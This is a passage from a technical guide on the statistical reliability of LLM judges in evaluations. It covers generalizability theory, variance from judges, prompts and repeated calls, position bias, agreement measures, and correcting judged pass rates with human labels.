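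If the target is the share of outputs that most graders would pass, one rating per output is not enough. In simulations in the earlier version of Guerdan and colleagues' study, the decision based on one rating differed from the decision of the whole population of graders on 30% of items. These errors may not cancel out. For the refund request, single ratings would give an average estimate of 0.78, but the share that most graders would pass is only 0.70. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change the simulations tested. Collecting extra ratings takes the least work on the calibration set because it is small, but three ratings for each of 200 outputs still require 600 human judgments.

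These problems limit what a corrected score means. A score of "80%, plus or minus 8.8 points" estimates what a particular group of graders would say under particular instructions, so a tester has to report those instructions with the number. The problems are not a reason to prefer the raw judge score, which depends on how the judge resolves the same ambiguous cases.

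## The case for counting every choice in the test as a source of error

Most published judge scores come from one judge model, one grading prompt and one set of settings, and nobody has corrected them with human labels. The tester could have made each of these choices differently, so on the fourth view of judge noise they are sources of error, just as the choice of items is. On this view, an interval that holds them fixed is too narrow for most of the claims people base on it.

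The five judges on the panel from an earlier section would pass 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 86% of the same system's outputs. If a tester picks one judge at random and has it grade 1,000 outputs, the usual margin of error is about 2.6 points, but four of the five judges have pass rates at least 4 points from the panel average of 78%. Only about a quarter of intervals calculated this way would contain that average. With 100 outputs, about 70% would, because the intervals are wider.

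All these intervals are valid for the chosen judge's own pass rate. A result of "82%, plus or minus 2.4 points" does not show that another competent tester would get a similar figure, though a reader may take it that way.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists faced this problem with human graders long before language models. A pupil's essay mark depends on the topic, the marker and the day, but the school wants to know how well the pupil writes. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the standard treatment, generalizability theory, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). In this theory, a test is a sample from all the tests that would have served equally well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies the idea to benchmarks by counting a score as dependable only if it generalizes from the items, judges and occasions in the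 test to others the tester might have used.

A factor is anything that can vary between versions of the test, such as the item, the prompt or the judge. Factors affect scores separately and in combination. Suppose Judge X passes polite refusals on 95% of calls and curt ones on 60%, while Judge Y passes polite refusals on 85% and curt ones on 90%. If the two kinds are equally common, Judge Y's pass rate is 10 points higher on average. This difference in overall strictness is the judge's main effect. But Judge Y's pass rate is 10 points lower on polite refusals and 30 points higher on curt ones. The departure of these two differences from the average difference is an interaction between judge and item.

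A factor is random if its levels stand in for others that would have worked as well, as 141 test questions stand in for all similar questions, and fixed if the tester cares only about the levels in the test. Which one it is depends on the claim being made, so the same judge can be fixed in one report and random in another.

The analysis has two steps. In the first, the tester runs a pilot in which every judge grades every item under every prompt, several times over, and estimates how much variance each factor and interaction contributes. The second step, the design study, uses these estimates to predict the precision of tests that nobody has run yet. For N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeated calls, the variance of the average score is

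σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item×prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item×judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt×judge)/(VM) + σ²(cell)/(NVM) + σ²(repeat)/(NVMR).

Each component is divided by the number of levels, or combinations of levels, that the test averages over. The "cell" term covers effects specific to one combination of item, prompt and judge, and the "repeat" term is the judge noise described in earlier sections. A test with several temperatures has similar terms for temperature. Three of the terms do not contain N, so adding items does not reduce them.

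### More items, worse coverage

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this theory to tests of language models. In one simulation, the tester picks a prompt, a judge and a temperature at random, grades each item once and computes the usual 95% interval, which ignores those three choices. The target is the average score over all the prompts, judges and temperatures that the tester might have picked. The interval contains the target 45% of the time with 20 items, but only 5% of the time with 2,000.

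The simulation's settings explain both figures. The variance from sources that differ from item to item totals about 0.121, so the interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.121/20) = 0.15 on each side with 20 items and 0.015 with 2,000. The error from the prompt, judge and temperature is the same for every item. Its variance is 0.051, so its typical size is 0.23 whether the test has 20 items or 2,000. With more items, the interval narrows around the average for one arbitrary setup, which is rarely within 0.015 of the target.

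Averaging over three prompts and allowing for their differences raises coverage to about 52%. Adding three judges brings it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brings it to the intended 95%.

These figures exaggerate the usual problem, because Messing deliberately made the three effects large and about equal. The full coverage at the end also depends on how the target is defined. The simulation includes only three judges and three temperatures, so a tester who uses them all has no error left from choosing among them. A judge outside the panel could still give a very different score.

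Real data show smaller but still substantial failures. For three datasets, Messing took each of the 45 combinations of five prompts, three temperatures and three models, and checked whether its 95% interval contained the average over the full set of combinations:

| Task | Coverage of the usual interval | Coverage after allowing for the setup |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with an answer key | 93% | 93% |
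| Safe-or-unsafe verdicts | 80% | 93% |
| Ratings of political ideology from 1 to 5 | 49% | 93% |

In the first task, the three models are the systems being tested, not judges, and each system's interval is compared with its own average. The usual interval does well there because prompt wording mattered little for two of the three systems. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where three models judged pairs of answers, the usual interval's coverage fell from about 95% with 100 comparisons to 79% with 2,000. Coverage was again measured against the average over judges and prompts, not the human votes.

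### 141 safety items and 50,760 calls

The safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing took 36 of its prompts and collected answers from four systems: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After three answers dropped out, 141 items remained, each a prompt paired with one system's answer. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged every item as safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five grading-prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

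The judges called 94% of the answers safe, and the design formula gives this figure a margin of 3.7 points. The sources of variance look very different for a single verdict and for the average:

| Source | Share of one verdict's variance | Levels averaged over | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' overall strictness | 0.8% | 3 | 43.8% |
| Items | about 18% | 141 | 20.8% |
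| Judges' disagreement about particular items | about 44% | 423 | 16.7% |
| Judges' reactions to particular prompts | about 1% | 15 | 12.4% |
| Repeated calls | 21% | 50,760 | under 0.5% |

Disagreement between judges about particular items is the largest source of variation in a single verdict, but much of it averages out over the 423 pairs of item and judge. Differences in overall strictness are far smaller, with judges typically about 2 points from the panel average. Because the test averages these differences over only three judges, they are the largest source of uncertainty in the final score. The three judge-related sources together account for about 73% of that uncertainty.

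Prompt wording on its own contributed under 0.5%, and temperature had a negligible effect. A tester who reworded the grading prompt and saw a stable score could easily conclude that the result was robust, even though a different judge would have changed it.

The 3.7-point margin may itself be too small. The 141 answers respond to only 36 prompts, and the analysis treats the four answers to one prompt as separate items. If an ambiguous prompt tends to produce borderline answers from all four systems, the 141 answers provide less information than 141 independent items would.

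Messing also tested whether the judges disagreed because some of them were weak. Nine judges in three panels graded 24 of the items. Disagreement about particular items made up 24% of a verdict's variance in the original panel, 28% among open-weight models and 61% among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger judges evidently do not converge on the same verdicts. But the percentages are shares of different totals and come from only 24 items, so they are weak evidence that strong judges disagree more in absolute terms.

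### Where nine times the budget should go

The published shares are enough to reconstruct the main variance components and try out other designs. Suppose a tester starts with the usual design of one prompt, one judge and one call per item, and can afford nine times as many calls. Leaving out the smallest components, the formula gives:

| Items | Prompts | Judges | Repeats | Judge calls | Standard error (points) |
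|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 141 | 3.8 |
| 141 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1,269 | 3.7 |
| 1,269 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,269 | 3.4 |
| 141 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1,269 | 2.8 |
| 141 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1,269 | 1.9 |

Repeating calls barely reduces the standard error. Using nine times as many items reduces it only slightly more and requires nine times as many outputs from the systems under test. Combining three prompts with three judges halves it, matching the 49% reduction Messing reports for this design. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats lowers it by only another 5% and costs 120 times as much as the usual design.

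An earlier section recommended spending the same kind of budget on new items instead. That is right when the judge and prompt are held fixed, because new items then reduce all the variance. If the score is meant to hold for other judges and prompts too, this section's recommendation is the right one, because new items leave most of the variance in this dataset unchanged.

A tester can find out which case applies with far fewer than 50,000 calls. In a separate study of ideology ratings, Messing compared a full run of 54,000 calls, which cost $75, with a subset of 4,050 calls that would have cost $16. The subset gave the correct ranking of the main sources of variance. Its estimate of the full design's variance was within 6% for pairwise choices but about 26% too low for ratings. A new pilot might be less accurate, because this subset was part of the data it was used to predict.

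Averaging over judges and prompts can also make verdicts more accurate. On 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, leaving ties aside, ratings from a single judge matched the human voter's choice 67.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for ratings averaged over three judges and five prompts. In a smaller study of 50 answers about state institutions, with nine human raters, averaging raised accuracy from 76.3% to 80.2%. But about a quarter of the individual setups did at least as well as the averaged ratings, so a tester with good reasons for choosing a particular judge and prompt may lose accuracy by adding others.

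### Ratings and pairwise choices

The same judges can produce different patterns of error depending on what the tester asks them to do. In the ideology study, four models answered political questions, and three judges assessed the answers in two ways, by rating how conservative an answer was from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two answers. Each method used 150 items, with the same numbers of prompts, temperatures and repeats as the safety study.

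| Source | Share of one verdict's variance, ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Judges' disagreement about particular items | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Judges' overall tendencies | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Residual | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Most of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the answers. Pairwise choices depended much more on the judge. Depending on the setup, Claude Haiku chose the first answer in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini in 55% to 71%. Part of the reason was that the judges tended to choose whichever answer came second. They did so about 81% of the time in the pilot, and still 66% of the time after Messing balanced the order and adjusted for position.

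The panel average of 34% describes these judges poorly, and a wider interval would not make it more useful. Messing therefore leaves this dataset out of the coverage comparison and recommends finding what is wrong with the grading. An analysis of variance can reveal that judges are in effect answering different questions, but someone then has to fix the instructions or replace a judge.

Messing projects that using one judge instead of three would raise the variance of the average by 23% for ratings and 101% for pairwise choices. These projections must leave out the judges' overall tendencies, because Messing also projects that doubling the items would cut the variance by about 40% under both methods, which would be impossible with 150 items if those tendencies were included. If they were added back, using one judge would roughly double the variance for ratings and triple it for pairwise choices.

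This does not show that ratings are better everywhere, because the ratings and choices in this study differed in how the questions were phrased as well as in the response format. Pairwise choices also avoid some known faults of ratings. For example, judges tend to bunch their scores near the middle of the scale, but a tendency that affects both answers equally does not change their order.

### Choosing the setup that gives the best score

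The argument for a wider interval is stronger when someone benefits from a high score. A developer who tries K setups and reports the best one gains, on average, the maximum of K random draws. For 27 draws from a normal distribution, this is about two standard deviations above the mean. If pass rates vary across setups with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 27 setups will look about 6 points better than the average one, and the usual interval doesn't account for this gain.

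*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch. Messing used the Arena data to estimate how many rating points a developer could gain by submitting that many variants and publishing only the best result. The estimated gain was 45 points with human voters and 56 with a single judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cut it to 32. A fixed setup that the developer announces in advance would also prevent some selection of results, but it would not help against a developer who submits many variants of the system.

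### A regression model for graders

The variance approach measures how much judges differ in general. A tester can also estimate specific effects directly, such as how a particular judge differs from human graders or whether it gives long answers higher grades. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian generalised linear models for this. Such a model predicts a grade from a weighted sum of inputs. A link function connects the sum to the type of grade, so the same framework can handle pass-or-fail verdicts, scores from 1 to 10 and counts of mistakes.

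For pass-or-fail verdicts from humans and a judge on two systems, the model could be

ln[P(pass)/P(fail)] = β₀ + β₁·judge + β₂·weaker system + β₃·judge·weaker system,

where "judge" is 1 for a verdict by the model and 0 for one by a human, and "weaker system" is 1 or 0 in the same way. The coefficient β₁ is then the difference between the judge and the humans on the stronger system, and β₃ shows how this difference changes for the weaker one. A Bayesian analysis gives each coefficient a range of plausible values with their probabilities. The tester can therefore compare the systems and assess the judge in one analysis, which is the framework's main attraction.

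In the report's two-system example, humans pass 80% of the stronger system's outputs and 50% of the weaker one's, while the judge passes 78% and 60%. With unlimited data, the coefficients would be β₀ = 1.39, β₁ = −0.12, β₂ = −1.39 and β₃ = 0.53. The judge has the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.70) for both systems, which differ only in their share of bad outputs. That difference makes β₃ positive, even though the result looks like favouritism towards the weaker system.

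A second regression avoids the mistake by predicting the judge's verdict from the human verdict. The log-odds of a pass would be 2.20 for good outputs and −0.85 for bad ones for both systems, so adding the system as an input would change nothing. UK AISI notes that the models can be adapted to many questions about graders, and the tester has to choose the version that fits the question.

### One named judge, or three that stand for many

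A team that will always use the same judge and prompt, for example to screen the support agent's answers before customers see them, can argue that other judges are irrelevant. In generalizability theory, the judge and prompt are then fixed factors, so their main effects are part of the quantity being estimated. The ordinary interval already accounts for variation in how the judge scores particular items.

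This reply is correct, but it applies to few published claims. A reader who sees a system described as "94% safe" will usually take it as a fact about the system. Even a named judge may change. Messing notes that the MT-Bench code refers to its judge by a general name, which has pointed to different versions of the model over time.

Treating prompts as random also assumes that no version is systematically better than the others. A tester who has spent weeks improving a grading prompt has good reason to reject that assumption. The estimated variance depends on which alternatives the tester writes. Messing's figure of under 0.5% comes from five prompts that varied in wording and framing but kept the same task and output format, and Messing expects larger differences if the task and format vary too.

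For judges, the analysis takes a middle course. Messing classes them as a fixed factor, because the tester chose them deliberately and there are too few to estimate the variance of a wider population. Yet the design formula still includes σ²(judge)/M, based on the spread within the panel. The two stricter readings give different margins for the safety score:

| What the score is meant to describe | Margin (points) |
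|---|---|
| The average of these three judges | 2.8 |
| Messing's calculation | 3.7 |
| The average of a wider population of similar judges | about 5 |

The first margin leaves out the judges' overall strictness, since all three panel members took part. Zhu and colleagues treat their panel the same way in *CyclicJudge*. The last margin treats the three judges as a random sample, which increases the estimated variance between them by half and requires a multiplier larger than 1.96.

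Even 5 points may be optimistic, because three judges are too few to show reliably how much judges vary in general. The standard deviation of their strictness is about 2.6 points, but if strictness follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.4 to about 17 points. Testers also choose well-known models, which may share mistakes, rather than drawing judges at random from a population. The safety study had no human labels for its 141 items, and its margin reflects only how much the panel's verdict might change.

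Messing also notes that the analysis does not model interactions between the system and the judge, which matters when comparing systems. The general formula in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter has a separate term for these interactions. The safety study pools the answers of all four systems into one set of items. If Gemini scored Grok's answers more harshly than the other systems' answers, the analysis would treat this as disagreement about particular items and divide it by 423. But each judge's full effect would remain in Grok's score, averaged over at most three judges, and collecting more answers from Grok would not reduce it.

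## How much of a judge's error is random

Repeated calls remove only judge noise. They help with Judge A, which makes its mistakes independently on each call, but not with Judge B, which repeats its mistakes. As an earlier section showed, a vote of five cuts Judge A's wrongful rejections from 10% to 0.9%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.66 from call to call, the rate would fall only to 9.4%.

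Testers who accept the judged pass rate, or who correct it with human labels, can use the same intervals for both kinds of judge. Whether voting and averaging help depends on which kind of judge a tester has.

### Flip rates and reliability coefficients

Suppose a judge grades one output ten times and passes it seven times. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. Ayyagari defines it as the share of pairs of verdicts that disagree. Ten verdicts form 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, so the flip rate is 47%. The pair version is never smaller than the majority version, and for a nearly stable judge it is almost twice as large.

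The majority version of the flip rate is the share of single verdicts that a vote of very many calls would overturn, so voting cannot lower a judge's error rate by more than that share.

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same outputs again. A judge that grades 100 outputs twice and gives 92 of them the same verdict both times has a retest agreement of 92%. For numerical scores, testers often use the correlation between the two sets of scores instead.

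The intraclass correlation, the ρ in the design effect from an earlier section, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than between repeated scores of the same output. If the outputs' average scores have a variance of 3 and repeated scores of one output have a variance of 1, the correlation is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If the same judge grades more similar outputs, whose average scores have a variance of only 1, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the judge is no noisier.

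Chance-corrected agreement allows for matches that would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two graders who each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items by luck alone, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two sets of grades and to ordered scales.

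For the two hypothetical judges, with a true pass rate of 0.80, the measures are:

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, against the judge's own majority | 14% | 0% |
| Flip rate, between pairs of calls | 23% | 0% |
| Retest agreement | 77% | 100% |
| Intraclass correlation, or kappa between two calls | 0.34 | 1 |
| Agreement with the reference standard | 86% | 86% |
| Kappa with the reference standard | 0.58 | 0.58 |

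Judge A's flip rate of 14% equals its error rate, because its majority verdict is right on every output. Judge B has the same error rate and never flips.

### Fifty calls per question

Yagubyan had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge made every comparison 50 times at the default temperature of 1. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question, averaged 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%. Each judge had 8 questions (28%) with flip rates above 20%. One question reached 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

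A single call matched the majority of the 50 calls 86.6% of the time. A vote of 3 calls raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11 calls on average. On the 15 less stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 calls.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced verdict flips more for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4.1-mini. Over ten calls per question, GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts were evenly split.

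These figures probably overstate the noise in an ordinary test. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Both judges are also small, older models. The order of the two answers varied at random between calls, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would have appeared to flip on about half the calls, even though it never changed its verdict for a given order.

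This study also uses the judge's own majority verdict as its reference. Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as incorrect, but a judge that chose the worse answer on all 50 calls would have a flip rate of zero. The study finds that 11 calls are usually enough for the vote to settle, but it may settle on the wrong answer.

### Consistent judges that favour one position

Position bias, a preference for the answer shown first or the one shown second, is a clear example of repeatable error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks at temperature zero, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They showed the judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. A judge that always chose the first answer would have the maximum bias of 0.5 and perfect retest reliability.

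Two of the judges gave highly repeatable verdicts but favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, so one position won roughly 69% of its comparisons. A tester who had checked only whether verdicts repeat would have rated it among the most dependable judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a retest reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The other 19 judges had biases below 0.10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.002, so strong position bias is not a general property of current judges.

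Repeating the call with the answers in the same order cannot correct a judge's bias toward one position. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this bias if it is constant. Testers can therefore correct some repeatable errors without human labels, but they have to know what to vary.

Comparing retest reliability with accuracy gives a rough idea of how many errors recur. JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, has objectively correct answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 80.4% of its items correctly. If the judge had been equally likely to err on every item, independently on each call, two runs would have disagreed on about 2 × 0.196 × 0.804 = 32% of items. Its retest reliability on JudgeBench was 0.915, so the two runs disagreed on at most about 8.5% of items.

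With two possible verdicts, each disagreement has one right verdict and one wrong one, so an average run is wrong in half of the disagreements. The share of errors that recurred is then at least 1 − 0.085/(2 × 0.196), or about 78%. This figure is approximate because Norman and colleagues measured accuracy and consistency in separate runs.

The average retest reliability of 16 of the judges was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, so the harder questions in JudgeBench made them somewhat less consistent. The harder questions also made some judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict after a swap on 12.7% of MT-Bench items and 38% of JudgeBench items. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less sensitive to order on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

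Norman and colleagues also found that the judges matched human labels on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench items, but with a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot explain all of it, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages exclude items that humans called ties, while the kappas probably include them.

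### What repetition gains against human scores

A study that compares repeated verdicts with human labels can directly measure how much voting helps. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight judges decide whether summaries in the SummaC benchmark were consistent with their source articles. Each judge graded every summary three times. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The fourth column shows the calculated result of a vote if errors were independent and equally likely on every summary.

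| Judge | One run | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% | 79.2% |

Voting improved all three judges by only 1.2 to 2.5 points, and most of the errors remained. Llama, the least consistent judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 across the three runs), got about half of the gain that independent errors would have allowed, while Qwen (alpha of 0.79) got about an eighth. Turning sampling off made each judge slightly less accurate than an average single run.

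Consistency was lower on MT-Bench, where the alphas ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen was again the most consistent of the three, but it gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. Differences between repeated scores accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, the judges' overall strictness for 16.7%, and their reactions to particular essays for 14.3%. Only about a fifth of the variance that didn't come from the essays themselves was therefore random from call to call.

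All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. The most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human average and the strictest 189 below it. Averaging more calls would not have changed these gaps. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". After three calls per essay, the most accurate judges had a typical error of 165 points against the human scores. With the average amount of repeat noise, unlimited calls would lower that only to about 163.

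Some of the 165 points must come from errors by the human graders, because each essay had only one human score. In another set of essays, written in English, two trained raters scored each essay. On three of the four essay tasks in that set, the best judge was further from the human scores than the raters were from each other. On the fourth, one judge was slightly closer to the human scores than the raters were to each other.

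### Why the figures differ

The same verdicts can look stable or unstable depending on how consistency is measured. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, audited judges over 52,988 requests, using pass marks for consistency set in advance. In one test, a judge ranked ten candidate solutions, then ranked them again the next day in response to an identical request. It reproduced 78 of 100 rankings exactly, short of the required 99. In the same data, it kept its top choice 95% of the time and put 98.6% of the pairs of candidates in the same order. If two neighbours in a ranking of ten swap places, the ranking no longer matches exactly, but only one of its 45 pairs has changed order.

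An earlier test in the audit gave a much worse figure. A judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, then repeated its estimates in the same session. The median rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yet the estimates typically changed by less than 0.01. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so the judge had little basis for ranking them. The smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than a billionth, so tiny changes could reverse their order.

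Averaging more of a judge's answers makes each estimate more precise, but it cannot put solutions in a stable order when the judge rates them equally. Zhu and Zhang simulated a judge that gave up to 500 yes-or-no answers for each estimate, and the rankings never reached the required correlation of 0.90 in 500 attempts.

Close comparisons have a similar effect in other studies. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a pair-based flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests. Its verdict varied between calls on roughly one comparison in eight, and on those comparisons about 40% of pairs of calls disagreed. The same judge would therefore have a higher average flip rate on a test set with more close comparisons.

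Clear grading criteria tend to make verdicts more stable. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests whether legal research reports cite Chinese laws correctly, two rounds of judging agreed with a kappa of 0.95. In Yagubyan's study, both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge questions, but GPT-4o-mini's was 39% on coding. Each category had only a few questions, however. In *Same Input, Different Scores* (2026), Lau asked five judges to score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, ten times each. Completeness scores varied more than relevance scores, perhaps because the judges had no clear standard for how much an answer should cover.

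The response format also affects random error. Forcing a judge to choose between two nearly equal answers turns a small difference into a full win or loss. Yagubyan's judges gave the two answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but still usually picked a winner. Separate scores are noisy too. The intraclass correlations were 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If one answer scored 9 and the other 8, each scored once, that was therefore weak evidence that the first was better.

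A change in one output's score may also have little effect on the total score. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, regraded 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score all five times. A model's total score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by at most 0.0017 between runs, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled.

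Judges differ greatly in consistency, even under the same conditions. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found a flip rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both at temperature zero and on the same cloud platform. Several newer judges do well, though newer judges are not always steadier than older ones. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models with repeated calls, harmless additions to the prompt and changes of order. Each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts on average, even though the researchers had selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. However, on five-point scales they counted only moves of two points or more.

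The effect of temperature also depends on the judge. In Lau's study, temperature zero nearly eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores but barely reduced it for the two Claude models. Sunkavalli estimates that sampling at temperature 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the repeat variance, depending on the judge.

Serving conditions account for some of the rest. Zhu and Zhang got the same ranking 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days, so waiting overnight made little difference. Four providers had median rates between 74% and 88%. Running the judge on a private server with batch-invariant routines helped only when the server was lightly loaded. Under heavy load, disagreement rose more than eightfold.

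### When the judge is replaced

Changing the judge replaces one set of repeatable errors with another. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. Moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised the average by 125 points. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores by more than chance could explain. A school that changed judges between one year and the next could mistake the resulting shift in marks for a change in its pupils' writing.

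Regrading old work can reveal such a shift, which repeated calls to the new judge cannot. Sunkavalli calculated that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

Replacing a judge can also change which outputs are selected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested the replacement of Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of written proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, which is not far from the 70% or so that would have changed if the new 30% had been chosen at random.

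Ayyagari compared the effect of rerunning one judge with the effect of adding other judges. Ayyagari expected 15 rankings of one model above another to hold. Of these, 12 held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that assessed them. Gemini's sets of the top one, three and five models were the same in every run. On these benchmarks, a tester who relied on Gemini alone would have underestimated how much the results depended on the judge.

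### Measuring the random share in one test

The share of random error varies so much that a tester has to measure it for each judge and task. The most direct way is to have the judge regrade outputs that humans have already labelled. In the calibration set from an earlier section, the judge rejected 15 of the 150 good outputs. On a second grading, Judge A would reject only one or two of those 15, while Judge B would reject them all.

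Suppose the judge again rejects 12 of the 15, or 80%. Its overall rejection rate for good outputs is 10%, so the correlation between its errors is (0.80 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.78. At this correlation, the model that gave 9.4% for a correlation of 0.66 predicts that a vote of five would lower wrongful rejections by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The tester should repeat the calculation for bad outputs, because a judge may be erratic on one kind of output and consistently wrong on the other.

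Grading all 200 calibration outputs a second time takes 200 judge calls and no extra human work. Fifteen errors are too few to estimate precisely the share that recurs (the 95% Wilson interval is 55% to 93%), but they are enough to rule out a judge like Judge A. More calls per output would distinguish outputs on which the judge's verdict varies from those it consistently gets wrong. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checked the stability of its language-model judges. Without human labels, such a check measures the noise but cannot show whether the stable verdicts are right.

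The repeated calls should use the same prompt, settings and provider as the test, with caching turned off. If the judge compares two answers, the tester should repeat some calls with the answers in the same order and some with the order reversed, to separate judge noise from position bias.

If a person mistakenly labels a bad output as good, a judge that correctly fails it every time will appear to make a repeatable error. Before concluding that a judge is consistently wrong, the tester should have a second person check the outputs where the judge's verdict differs from the human label on every run.

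## Whether a judge's error rates hold from one system to another

The 200 human labels in the running example all concern outputs from one system. A team that releases a new version every month would like to reuse them, because labels are the expensive part of a corrected score. The Rogan–Gladen formula would allow this if the judge's sensitivity and specificity depended only on the judge. A tester could then measure those two rates once and use them to correct the judged pass rate of any number of systems, with judge calls only. PPI normally requires new labels for each system, because it starts from that system's human pass rate.

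### A different mix of good and bad outputs

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates can be reused. They assume that a verdict depends only on whether the output is good, so sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and the test. The share of good outputs can differ between the two, and often will, because a team may have collected its labels long before the test or deliberately included many bad outputs to study the judge's mistakes.

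The weaker system from the first section has a true pass rate of 0.50 and a judged rate of 0.60. Even if 75% of the calibration outputs are good, that share does not affect the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, because the tester estimates sensitivity from the good outputs alone and specificity from the bad ones alone. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50, which equals the true pass rate.

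PPI overestimates the pass rate here. Humans and the judge each pass 75% of the calibration set, but the judge passes only 60% of the test set. PPI therefore gives 0.75 + (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.60, which is ten points too high. PPI++, with a weight λ of about 0.50, gives 0.675. It does worse than PPI here because only the judge's verdicts indicate that the test outputs are weaker, and PPI++ gives those verdicts less weight.

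The judge's pass rates in the two sets differ by J times the true difference, so the error of a PPI estimate is

(1 − λJ) × (θ in the calibration set − θ in the test).

This is zero for every mix only if λ = 1/J. Fiedler proves that the PPI formula is then identical to Rogan–Gladen. Using one system's labels to test another therefore means dividing by J with either formula.

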